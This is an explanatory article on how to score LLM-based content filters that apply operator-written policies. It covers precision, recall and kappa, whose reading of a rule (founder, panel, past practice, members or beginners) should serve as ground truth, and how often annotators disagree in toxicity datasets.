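# What counts as ground truth when evaluating filters for custom subjective policies

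## What is a custom-policy filter, and what does it take to score one?

Online services use automatic classifiers to find posts, messages and chatbot replies that break their rules. For years these classifiers had built-in categories. A company trained one to recognise toxicity or sexual content, and every service that used it got the same definition. A custom-policy filter instead applies a policy written in ordinary language by the operator, the person or organisation that also decides what the filter does on its service. The filter, usually a language model, takes the policy and an item as input and classifies the item as violating the policy or not.

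Custom-policy filters are most appealing for rules that no standard list of harms contains. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. A filter for hate speech and violence would have let those messages through. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues at IBM, 2026) mentions companies that want rules about how a chatbot discusses competitors, a subject with very little public training data.

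To measure how well such a filter works, someone first has to judge which items break the rule. For a rule about refunds, this mostly takes careful reading, but reasonable people disagree about which items break a rule about tone or respect.

### How the filter gets its rule

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is the best-known classifier with fixed categories. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, where "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that the same text gets the same score wherever it appears, even though what people find toxic depends on local norms.

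People train a classifier like this by labelling thousands of examples and adjusting the model until its outputs match their labels. The written definition is not an input to the training, so the model learns whatever patterns are in the labels, including unintended ones. For example, Perspective's public definition covers comments that are both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that labellers were told either criterion was enough, so the model learned a broader concept than the one its users read about. An operator who wants a different rule needs new labels and has to retrain the model.

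OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the other approach. gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download. Each model takes a policy and the content to judge under it, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a conclusion. OpenAI's example is a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Because the policy is in the input rather than the weights, the forum can edit a sentence and the new rule will apply to the next post. In the software wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents under the title *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message (the slot that holds a model's standing instructions) and the reply ends in the word VIOLATION or SAFE. The operator then decides what to do, such as hide the post, send it to a person, or do nothing.

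Policies often have many rules. *LPG* (2026) defines the general task for a policy with any number of written rules. The filter must judge whether the content is safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, identify which rules it violates. *SafePyramid* (2026) requires the complete set, so a filter that catches one violation but misses another fails. If the policy has a single rule, the filter only has to decide whether the content violates it.

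gpt-oss-safeguard is now a year old and still a reasonable choice; OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added a set of ready-made policies for it in March. But several newer systems compete with it, and many of them skip the written reasoning. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, call these "decision models": they return scores for answers fixed in advance, which makes them fast enough for live chat. PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, came out in October 2026. Later that month Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduced a model that answers many policy questions about an item in one pass.

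Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, shows how a decision model gets its number. The operator writes a yes-or-no question and can add a definition and a level of strictness. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the model then computes a raw score for "yes" and another for "no" as the next word, and ignores every other word. An exponential formula turns the pair into a probability:

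score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as a violation. A low threshold catches more violations and raises more false alarms.

Small services are already moving this way. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after December 31, 2026, and offers no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. On forums that run Discourse software, administrators supply a prompt that defines toxic content for their own community, according to Discourse's *Setting up toxicity detection in your community*.

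A model that is given a rule may not apply it. *LPG* reports that models which reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on ideas about safety from their training. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports scores of 0.766 for CoPE-B-S1 and 0.045 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 on the company's own test of how closely a model follows a supplied policy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on the task the classifier was trained for. Operators therefore need to test a filter on their own rule.

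### A rule about talking down to beginners

For example, a forum for film photographers might ban "replies that talk down to beginners". A newcomer writes that their first roll of film came back blank and asks what went wrong, and three members reply. The table gives the label for each reply under the forum's rule and under a stricter rule that bans "replies that talk down to beginners, or that send them elsewhere instead of answering".

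| Reply | Forum's rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| "If loading a camera is too hard for you, stick to your phone." | Violation | Violation |
| "Welcome! This happens to everyone once. The pinned guide on loading film shows what to check." | Fine | Violation |
| "It's on page 12 of the manual." | Contested | Violation |

The friendly reply about the pinned guide has the same text in both columns but opposite labels. Such a label is policy-conditioned, meaning that it is correct only relative to a stated policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained their filter on sets of policies that contradict one another, so that identical content carried opposite labels depending on the policy beside it. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get many of those examples wrong, so the filter had to read the policy to do well. They tested it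 the same way, on content and policies it had not seen. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies the idea to images, where a policy that permits sexual content lets through images that a stricter policy would flag.

One common test, running the filter on a public collection of comments marked "toxic" or "not toxic", cannot show whether it enforces the photographers' rule, because the labellers were applying some other rule, often an unstated one. Chakrabarti and colleagues complain that most public benchmarks do not disclose the guidelines their labellers worked from.

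The reply about the manual poses a different problem. One reader sees a quick and accurate pointer, while another hears "you should have looked before bothering us". Both know the forum, have read the rule, and are judging with care. An item is contested when informed people who apply the same policy still give it different labels. Naming the policy was enough to settle the pinned-guide reply, but it doesn't settle this one. Baracaldo and colleagues would blame the rule, because they argue that free-form policies invite ambiguous readings that nobody can reliably enforce or test.

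The stricter rule removes the ambiguity because it tests what a reply contains instead of its tone. Anyone can see that the manual reply sends the beginner elsewhere. But the rule also bans the friendly reply, which the forum would presumably like to keep.

### Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy

Suppose the forum's founder labels 100 replies by hand under the original rule and then runs the filter on the same 100. The founder's verdicts serve as the reference labels, the labels against which the filter's output is scored. (The counts here are invented for the example.)

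| | Founder: violation | Founder: fine |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: violation | 16 | 8 |
| Filter: fine | 4 | 72 |

Precision is the share of the filter's flags that are correct according to the reference. The filter flagged 24 replies and the founder agrees with 16 of those flags, so precision is 16/24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the violations in the reference that the filter caught. It caught 16 of 20, so recall is 0.80. With poor precision the forum hides harmless replies, and with poor recall beginners go on being snubbed.

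F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the filter and the reference match, which here is (16 + 72)/100, or 0.88. It looks better than the other figures mainly because most replies are harmless and easy to classify. A filter that never flagged anything would score 0.80 on these replies, and 0.98 on a forum where only 2 replies in 100 break the rule. Published accuracies also differ in what counts as a correct item. In one of its internal tests, OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model's verdicts match the golden set (a collection of items labeled by people the operator trusts) on all of them. This is much harder than matching on one policy at a time.

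All four measures need the founder's labels. Without them, there are 24 flagged replies and no way to call any of them a mistake. The formulas measure how closely two sets of labels match, but they don't determine which set to treat as the truth. If the filter's verdicts were the reference and the founder were being tested, precision and recall would swap values, while F1 and accuracy would stay the same.

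### Agreement between two people

A volunteer moderator labels the same 100 replies without seeing the founder's verdicts. The founder and the moderator both flag the same 13 replies. Each also flags 7 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 73. They agree on 13 + 73 = 86 replies, so their raw agreement is 0.86.

Some of that agreement would arise even if they were labelling at random. Each of them flags 20 replies in 100. Two people who flagged a random fifth of the replies would both flag one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they would agree 0.68 of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure that dates from 1960, removes that share:

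kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the founder and the moderator, kappa is (0.86 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Hoover and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 between their training labels and human annotators' labels, for policies that mostly concern what a business's chatbot may do.

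Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction to more than two labellers, if every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing labels and with graded scales, such as a rating of rudeness from 1 to 5, where small disagreements count less than large ones.

The correction matters most when violations are rare. If two labellers each flag 2 replies in 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96 replies but on none of the violations. Their raw agreement is 0.96, while their kappa is about −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Kappa also changes with the share of violations, even when the number of disagreements stays the same. If the founder and the moderator had each flagged half of the replies and still differed on 14, their kappa would have been 0.72 instead of 0.56. Comparing kappas across datasets is therefore risky unless violations are about equally common in them.

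With a second set of human labels to hand, the forum can score its filter again. Say that the filter's 24 flags include 12 of the moderator's 20 violations. The filter's output is the same as before, down to the last reply, but its scores are not:

| Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Moderator | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

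The moderator, scored against the founder in the same way, gets an F1 of 0.65, so the filter matches the founder better than the forum's own moderator does. We can't tell from these scores whether it is a good filter or a good copy of one person's judgment of what is condescending.

Real evaluations have the same gap. Hartmann and colleagues observe that when researchers test Perspective on somebody else's dataset, the result shows how closely its scores match that dataset's labels and whatever concept lies behind them. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of political incivility. Poor classification may explain part of that low score, but part of it is surely due to the difference between incivility in politics and toxicity in comment threads.

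A reported accuracy, then, measures how often the filter agrees with whoever labeled the examples. On the photographers' forum, that could be the founder who wrote the rule, the moderators who enforce it, the beginners it is supposed to protect, or another language model. Scoring the filter requires deciding whose judgment it should match.

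## Whose reading of the policy should be the standard?

A forum that wants a label for "It's on page 12 of the manual" can get one from at least six sources. It can use the founder's ruling, convene a panel of trained reviewers, or look up what moderators did with similar replies in the past. It can also show the rule to an outsider who knows nothing else about the forum, ask all its members, or ask only the beginners. These sources will often disagree, so the filter's score measures agreement with the chosen source.

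### The founder or a panel

The founder is the obvious choice because they wrote "replies that talk down to beginners" and know what prompted it. A score against the founder's verdicts measures how well the filter could stand in for that one person, which may be all a small forum wants. The score misleads when the verdicts depend on information the filter never received. Suppose the founder condemns the manual reply because its writer has been curt with newcomers for years. The filter receives only the rule and the reply, so passing the reply counts as an error even though nobody could have learned of the writer's history from those two texts.

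Using a panel reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but people may read a policy differently even when they work for the same company. Stack Overflow's *Welcome Wagon* (2018) describes how 57 employees of the company, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, sorted 3,992 comments into fine, unwelcoming and abusive. Four of them rated no comments unwelcoming, while three gave that rating to more than a fifth of the comments they saw. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters, was 0.39.

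Training and written guidelines should help, though reviewers can drift away from both. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave four people twelve guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Two of them labelled the sentences directly, and reported that they increasingly relied on their own criteria and checked the guidelines mainly for hard cases. The other two named the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the labels from those. Agreement between this second pair (alpha) was 0.46 and 0.58 on the labels in two batches, but only 0.29 and 0.39 on the guidelines. Two reviewers can therefore agree that a reply breaks the rule but disagree about why. A score against a panel measures how closely a filter follows the house reading of the policy, and it becomes misleading once the reviewers' habits have replaced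 the rule they learned.

### Past decisions

The forum already has old removals, perhaps thousands, but they can include harmless comments and miss unfriendly ones, as Stack Overflow found with user flags. In *The Unfriendly Robot*, Punyon and Montrose (2020) describe a classifier they trained on every comment that users had flagged as offensive, plus an equal number of random comments labelled "not unfriendly". It reached 85% accuracy on held-out comments. When they read through its errors, some of the "false positives" were unfriendly comments that nobody had flagged, and some of the "false negatives" were harmless comments, such as "Thank you", that someone had flagged.

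Based on the flags that moderators had accepted, 0.105% of comments were unfriendly. The median volunteer from outside the company put the figure at 3.5%, about 33 times as high. Part of the difference arose because the volunteers were looking for unfriendliness, while ordinary users were looking for answers to programming questions. Still, most comments in the "fine" pile were there only because nobody had complained about them, and no moderator had ever judged them.

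Moderators also contradict one another. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit's moderation logs, collects comments on which different moderators took contrasting actions. In one example, a moderator reversed an earlier decision, a second moderator contradicted the first, and the comment was finally removed. The study compares language models' decisions with the moderators' last one. That gives each comment one label, but the label might have been the opposite if the moderators had stopped one decision earlier.

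So a score against past enforcement measures how well the filter would continue the forum's existing practice. The score is most misleading when the forum is buying a filter because its enforcement was inconsistent. The photographers' moderators may have ignored hundreds of snubs, and a filter that catches those snubs will appear to raise false alarms.

### The plain meaning of the text

An outside reader, like the filter, has only the rule and the reply. Chakrabarti and colleagues favour the outside reader's interpretation as the standard for their filter, CoPE. They observe that large platforms mostly don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion, and write their policies accordingly. For training, Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted policies clear enough that independent human readers would reach the same labels, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between them. It didn't matter to them whether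 the resulting decisions were wise, as long as the policy's text determined the label.

A score on such a policy measures whether the filter can read and apply instructions. But many rules that operators care about would not qualify. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that require guessing an author's intentions, and they concede that highly subjective categories may miss the threshold. "Talk down to beginners" would probably miss it. The outsider's label on a rule like that is one reading among several, and anyone who scored a filter against it would be treating a guess as the meaning of the text.

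Language models can also interpret the same policy differently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, one model cited the definition of rudeness more often, and the other cited the exceptions more often.

Readers also consider more than a policy's wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgments about whether someone broke a rule track human ones, and depend on the rule's purpose as well as its text. A reader who thinks about why the forum's stricter rule exists might allow the friendly reply about the pinned guide, even though the text bans it.

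The form of the question also changes the answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple rules, including ones for forum comments, school meals and pets. They asked some people whether an item had the features a rule prohibited, and others whether it broke the rule. The second group found fewer violations, even though the rule depended entirely on those features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and between 15 and 20 for school meals and pets. An operator who turns a policy into a checklist for outside readers will tend to get a harsher reference than one who asks them about the policy directly.

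### The members or the beginners

A vote among members would show what the community tolerates. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared 863 registered users with professional moderators on ten uncivil comments from AOL's comment sections. The users' choices matched the professionals' 54% of the time (kappa 0.086). The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments, while the professionals published half. Barnoy doesn't treat the professionals as a neutral gold standard, because their employer trains them to manage its risks.

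The users' reasons are more informative than the low kappa. In about a third of their decisions to publish, they said that the comment was toxic but not bad enough to remove. The survey question was what should happen to the comment, not whether it broke a rule. Judged against their decisions, a filter that correctly reported a violation in those comments would be marked wrong. A vote would create a further problem for the photographers, because most people who vote on a forum are regulars, and the rule exists to restrain regulars.

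Research on condescension gives a reason to ask the beginners. *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) describes condescension as a speaker presuming a higher status than the listener, who rejects that presumption. People often condescend without realising it, so on this account the person who wrote the manual reply is a poor judge of it, and so is a founder who has been loading cameras for thirty years. The paper's dataset was built from Reddit replies that quoted part of a comment and called it condescending, with crowd workers checking that the accusation was real. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) discusses similar evidence that outside labellers were less likely to notice implicit cyberbullying than the people who had posted about it.

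Newcomers do not always see more offences. Later in 2018, Stack Overflow (2018) extended its rating exercise to moderators and users, 525 of whom rated comments for at least 15 minutes. Employees still rated the highest share of comments as unwelcoming, followed by moderators and then ordinary registered users. The lowest share came from people who had volunteered to help make the site more welcoming, whom the company had invited partly for an outside perspective. Stack Overflow suspected that people become more sensitive as they become more invested in the site. Jon Ericson, a staff member, suggested that employees might instead have been primed to see unfriendliness because they kept hearing complaints about it.

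A score against beginners' labels measures whether the filter catches what beginners experience as a snub. The score is misleading if beginners mark down accurate answers they didn't want to hear. It is also misleading if the forum can only ask the beginners who stayed, because those who left after their first question would be the most useful judges but are the hardest to find.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

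*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, the people who label the data apply one written standard and set their own views aside. In descriptive annotation, they report their own judgment, so the labels work like survey answers. For the photographers, a prescriptive question would be "Does this reply talk down to beginners, as the guidelines define it?" A descriptive one would be "Do you feel that this reply talks down to beginners?"

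The choice between prescriptive and descriptive annotation changes what a disagreement means. If two prescriptive annotators disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the operator should find out which. Two descriptive annotators can disagree even when both have done the job properly, so kappa measures how divided people are, and a low value doesn't make the data bad. Prescriptive annotation needs thorough guidelines and people who have learned them, while descriptive annotation needs a defined population and enough people from it, which Röttger and colleagues put at dozens or even hundreds per item.

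Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize datasets whose creators didn't decide whether to enforce one policy or survey annotators' opinions. If annotators are told only to "mark the condescending replies", some will apply a rule they imagine the researchers have in mind, and others will go by how they feel. The labels can't be used to train or test a filter for one policy, because they don't follow one. They aren't a usable survey either, since nobody knows which annotators were giving their own opinion. Röttger and colleagues conclude that such datasets have no clear use, and that most datasets for subjective language tasks were of this kind.

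This seems right for contested items but a little too strong for the rest. They acknowledge that subjective tasks include clear-cut cases on which most people agree. A muddled dataset could still show that a filter is wrong to pass "If loading a camera is too hard for you, stick to your phone," though it couldn't help with the manual reply.

The founder, the panel and the outside reader all give prescriptive labels, provided they work from the policy's text. Members and beginners who give their own reactions provide descriptive labels. Past decisions are usually a mixture, because a member may flag a post for being annoying and a moderator may then remove it by applying a rule.

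The operator owns a custom policy, which is a reason to use prescriptive labels that apply the operator's standard. Röttger and colleagues give the example of an engineer at a social media company who needs models that apply the company's content policy. But an operator can still rule incorrectly under its own policy, and under some policies the test is how other people react.

### The final say and the right answer

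The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer decides. In an ordinary match the scorer's ruling is also final, but the players can say it was wrong because there is a scoring rule apart from the ruling. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion, especially at the margins of rules, but denied that this turns the law into scorer's discretion.

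The founder has the final say over the forum, and nobody can stop them from hiding the manual reply or rewriting the policy at any time. But the founder can still be wrong about whether a particular verdict follows from the policy as it stands.

The simplest way is a slip. In the invented test from the previous section, the filter flagged eight replies that the founder had called fine. Suppose the founder looks at those eight again and admits that three were violations. Precision rises from 0.67 to 0.79, recall from 0.80 to 0.83 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.81. (The founder should recheck some of the replies on which they agreed, too. Correcting only the disagreements can only raise the score.)

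A change of mind is different from a slip. In June the founder thinks the manual reply is fine. By September three newcomers have left after getting replies like it, and the founder starts removing such replies. The June labels now reflect an older rule. If both sets of labels stay in the reference, identical replies will have opposite labels under what is supposedly one policy, and no consistent filter can match them all.

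Some authors mean more than they wrote. Perhaps the founder has always found one-line answers condescending but never thought to say so. Scoring the filter against that unwritten rule tests whether it can guess the founder's preferences. The remedy is to add the rule to the policy and run the test again.

The manual reply may be one of Hart's marginal cases, where the text doesn't determine an answer. If so, the founder's ruling extends the rule. Somebody has to make that choice, and the founder has the best claim to it, but the filter can't be expected to apply the ruling until it is in the policy. The author's ruling deserves the most deference in such cases. When the text is clear, the ruling is evidence about the right label, and other careful readers can check it.

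### Rules that depend on other people's reactions

Now suppose the founder bans "content our members would find insulting". The correct label for a post then depends on the members. If the founder says nobody would mind a joke about digital cameras, but most members are insulted by it, the founder is wrong about what the rule bans. Although the founder prescribed the standard, only a descriptive survey of members can establish which posts violate it.

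Trained reviewers may not be able to predict reliably what members would say. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) surveyed 798 users of a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They asked the users what they would do with particular comments and what they thought the moderators would do. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.89, though neither closely matched the moderators' real decisions. Users seem to have based their predictions largely on their own opinions. Staff who try to predict members' reactions may do the same, which would have misled them on Stack Overflow, where the median employee found 6.5% of comments unwelcoming, nearly twice the median for everyone else.

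The operator still has to decide who counts as "our members", such as everyone with an account or only the people who posted this month. The operator also has to decide how many members must find a post insulting, because the rule doesn't specify a number and a survey can't settle it. The forum would remove far more posts at a threshold of one in five than at one in two.

The photographers' original rule could belong to either type. "Talk down to" might describe a tone an experienced moderator can recognise, or it might describe how the reply feels to the beginner. Punyon and Montrose took the second view of unfriendly comments on Stack Overflow. They thought the problem was usually the tone the reader experienced, and rarely the commenter's intent. If the photographers' founder agrees, the beginners' labels are the reference, and the founder's labels are only predictions of them.

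### Should the operator settle everything?

Users have to live under the founder's reading of a rule, and their support for the rule is poor evidence that they share that reading. In the survey by Koshy and colleagues, more than 70% of users supported four of the five rules, but the correlation between users' opinions about particular comments and what moderators had done with them was only 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule.

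Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation is a form of community governance that a prompt can't replace. Volunteers debate hard cases, members appeal, and norms shift as people argue about them. When a model takes over the work, moderators lose practice at it, and a community may start rewording its guidelines to suit the model. The researchers think models should only assist or supplement human decisions. Their argument is mostly conceptual, with no measurements of communities that have handed moderation to a model. But they identify a real gap in the founder's test, since the filter could match the founder on every reply without any other member having had a say.

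Minorities have the most to lose from the choice of whose reading counts. Röttger and colleagues warn that encoding one belief can leave out the views of marginalised people who had no part in choosing it. A majority vote wouldn't fix this. Stack Overflow reported majority ratings of its comments but added that feeling unwelcome is "not a majority vote kind of thing". The choice of judges also affects results in practice. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) reports that 14% of a system's toxicity verdicts changed when forum moderators chose whose views would count.

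The operator can reply that somebody has to decide, and that users are worse off when nobody does. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) stressed consistency. One said that people break rules more often when they don't know what is acceptable, and another that slow, uneven enforcement persuades scammers that the risk is worth taking. A single written standard is also easier to challenge. Röttger and colleagues count this as an advantage of prescriptive annotation, because anyone can read the guidelines and object to them, whereas nobody can argue with the averaged instincts of anonymous annotators. Koshy and colleagues allow that a community may have good reasons to accept a gap between users and moderators, for example if it is growing fast and wants to put long-time members ahead of newcomers. (The photographers can hardly use that excuse for a rule about protecting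 newcomers.)

When a rule leaves the judgment to the operator, the operator has the better claim to set the standard for scoring the filter. If the founder wants to know whether the filter will hide the replies they would hide, their own considered verdicts are the right reference, even if those verdicts are unpopular. But the score doesn't show that the rule is fair or that beginners feel better. The forum could check whether beginners agree with the founder by having some of them label the same 100 replies. If the filter matches the founder and both differ from the beginners, a better filter won't help, and the founder has to decide whether to rethink the rule.

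### Matching the standard to the rule

An operator can usually work out the standard by asking what would prove a label wrong. The table lists the answers for six kinds of rule that the photographers might adopt.

| Type of rule | Example | Standard it implies | What would prove a label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests what the text contains | "No replies that send beginners elsewhere instead of answering" | Plain meaning to careful outside readers | Pointing to the words of the reply |
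| Detailed code with definitions and exceptions | A two-page civility policy with examples | Trained reviewers, with the author ruling on gaps | Citing the clause that the reviewer missed |
| Short rule that relies on the author's sense of tone | "No replies that talk down to beginners", meaning a tone the founder recognises | The author's considered ruling | The author, on rereading the rule and the reply, withdraws the verdict |
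| Continues an existing practice | "Remove what we have always removed" | Past decisions, after a check for missed and reversed cases | Showing that moderators usually decided such cases the other way |
| Depends on the reaction of the whole community | "No content our members would find insulting" | A sample of members and a stated threshold | A survey of members |
| Depends on the reaction of a particular group | "No replies that make beginners feel unwelcome" | A sample of beginners and a stated threshold | A survey of beginners |

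## How much do people disagree about what is toxic, and why?

The choice among the founder, the moderators and the beginners matters mainly when their labels differ. Few researchers have checked how often that happens with custom rules. There is far more evidence on toxic comments and hate speech, because the people who build those datasets usually collect several labels per item and report how well they match.

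### Agreement in five datasets

For *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) hired six undergraduates to mark 11,498 texts from social media and language models as toxic or not. "Toxic" covered hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. The students had detailed instructions and three rounds of training, and Krippendorff's alpha for their toxicity labels was 0.56.

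Agreement was about as high in earlier datasets. Atil and colleagues list alphas of 0.46 for HateXplain, 0.51 for Social Bias Frames and 0.64 for ToxiGen. But annotators answered different questions about different kinds of text. For HateXplain they separated hate speech from merely offensive language, and for Social Bias Frames they could answer "maybe". ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups written by the language model GPT-3.

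In the largest study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), 36 annotators sorted 540,000 tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, following Twitter's written policy. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same categories for tweets in 15 African languages and reports kappas between 0.46 and 0.81.

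Two other projects asked people broader questions. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators read Reddit comments in their original threads and decided whether each might come across as toxic, polarizing or otherwise negative. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), 17,280 survey participants in the United States rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale.

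| Source | Question | Annotators | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | Is the text toxic? | 6 | Varies | Alpha 0.56 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Is the tweet hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy? | 36 (3 per language or country) | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.50; 0.36 to 0.65 by language |
| Muhammad and colleagues | Is the tweet hateful, abusive or neutral? | 3 to 11 per language | 3 or 4 | Free-marginal kappa 0.46 to 0.81 by language |
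| Schouten and colleagues | Might the comment seem toxic, polarizing or otherwise negative? | 3 per language | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.32 to 0.60 by language; mean 0.42 |
| Kumar and colleagues | How toxic is the comment, from "not at all" to "extremely"? | 17,280 | 5 | No coefficient; 15% of comments got five identical ratings |

These datasets cannot be ranked by their coefficients because their designs differ too much. For example, TRuST's alpha of 0.56 equals the kappa of the founder and the volunteer moderator in the invented test, who disagreed on 14 replies in 100. But nearly half of the texts in TRuST are toxic, so chance agreement is lower, and the same coefficient means that two students would disagree on about 22 texts in 100.

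AfriHate also corrects for chance differently, using a free-marginal kappa. This assumes that people labelling at random would pick every category equally often, even if they rarely use some of them in practice. With two categories, chance agreement is always 0.5. With the same 86 matches, the founder and the moderator would score (0.86 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.72 instead of 0.56. The formula may therefore partly explain why AfriHate's scores are higher than those of the other datasets.

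The difference in agreement may also come partly from the choice of tweets. For some languages, Muhammad and colleagues first had annotators pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, and they think this helps explain the high agreement in Hausa and Zulu. Tonneau and colleagues sampled from all tweets posted in a single day, of which only about 0.29% were hateful. When a category is rare, a few disagreements can greatly lower an agreement coefficient such as kappa. When the same annotators looked for scams, they agreed on more than 97% of tweets, yet their kappa averaged 0.25 across languages.

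Measured agreement can vary widely even within one study that uses one policy and one language. Tonneau and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 on a worldwide sample of English tweets and 0.64 on a sample from the United States. The two samples had different tweets and different groups of three annotators, and either difference could explain the gap.

The result from Kumar and colleagues looks the most alarming partly because of how they chose comments and counted disagreement. They found at least some disagreement on 85% of comments, but they deliberately included more comments that were likely to divide people. Half of their dataset had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, a range where a pilot study had found little agreement. They also used a five-point scale, on which one "slightly toxic" rating among four "not at all toxic" ratings counts as disagreement.

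Sharp splits were much less common. About 7.5% of comments had a variance of 3 or more, out of a possible 4.8. Even these comments can have a single dissenter, because four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "extremely toxic" give a variance of 3.2.

### Why two people label the same comment differently

Schouten and colleagues re-examined some of their English data to see what their annotators had disagreed about. The annotators had recorded whether each comment was toxic and, if so, what it implied, using separate fields for details such as the target and whether the comment described behaviour or an inborn quality. For 47 comments, the annotators compared their answers with everyone else's, corrected their own errors and sorted the remaining differences by cause.

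Before any corrections, the annotators had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the field. Once they had fixed errors and accepted answers that were different but equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every field. They put most of the remaining differences down to perspective, meaning that they still disagreed but accepted that the other answers rested on a valid reading. Disagreements that fitted none of the categories made up between 0% and 9%. (The percentages leave out differences that merely followed from an earlier one.)

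One comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was divine punishment and accused the president of abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, while the others recorded bad behaviour by the president or his government. All of them were right, since the comment implied both. Annotators had different perspectives on another comment, about whether Donald Trump had incited rioters. Its target could have been the Republican Party, Republicans in general, or only Trump's far-right supporters.

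This suggests that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean careless annotators. But Schouten and colleagues selected comments that the annotators already agreed were toxic, so the exercise covers only disagreement about what toxic comments imply. It doesn't cover disagreement about whether a comment is toxic, which matters most for a filter and where the English kappa was only 0.35. The annotators were also judging their own disagreements, and an outsider might have found more errors.

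Some disagreement about toxicity comes from labeling mistakes. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) excluded 19 of 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Tonneau and colleagues planted four known positives in each batch of 2,500 tweets, and annotators who missed them had to redo the whole batch.

Sometimes the text is unclear. One Reddit user equated the far-left Antifa with the far-right Proud Boys and suggested locking them in a cell together to fight it out. The three annotators for ToxiREX couldn't settle whether the user was wishing harm on both groups, wishing it mainly on Antifa, or predicting that both would behave badly.

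Annotators may also lack context. Muhammad and colleagues explain that the Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Someone who doesn't know where a tweet came from could easily misjudge it. Annotators can still disagree when they have context. The ToxiREX annotators could read the thread above each comment and had a mean kappa of 0.42, although the broad question they were asked probably added to the disagreement.

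People define "toxic" differently, which is easy to miss because everybody thinks they know what it means. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when judging whether a comment is toxic. About 60% mentioned insults, a third mentioned attacks on someone's identity, 19% mentioned profanity, and around 10% mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments. People don't list everything they would count, so these figures exaggerate the differences. Still, somebody who thinks of toxicity as derailing a discussion will label many comments differently from somebody who thinks of it as slurs.

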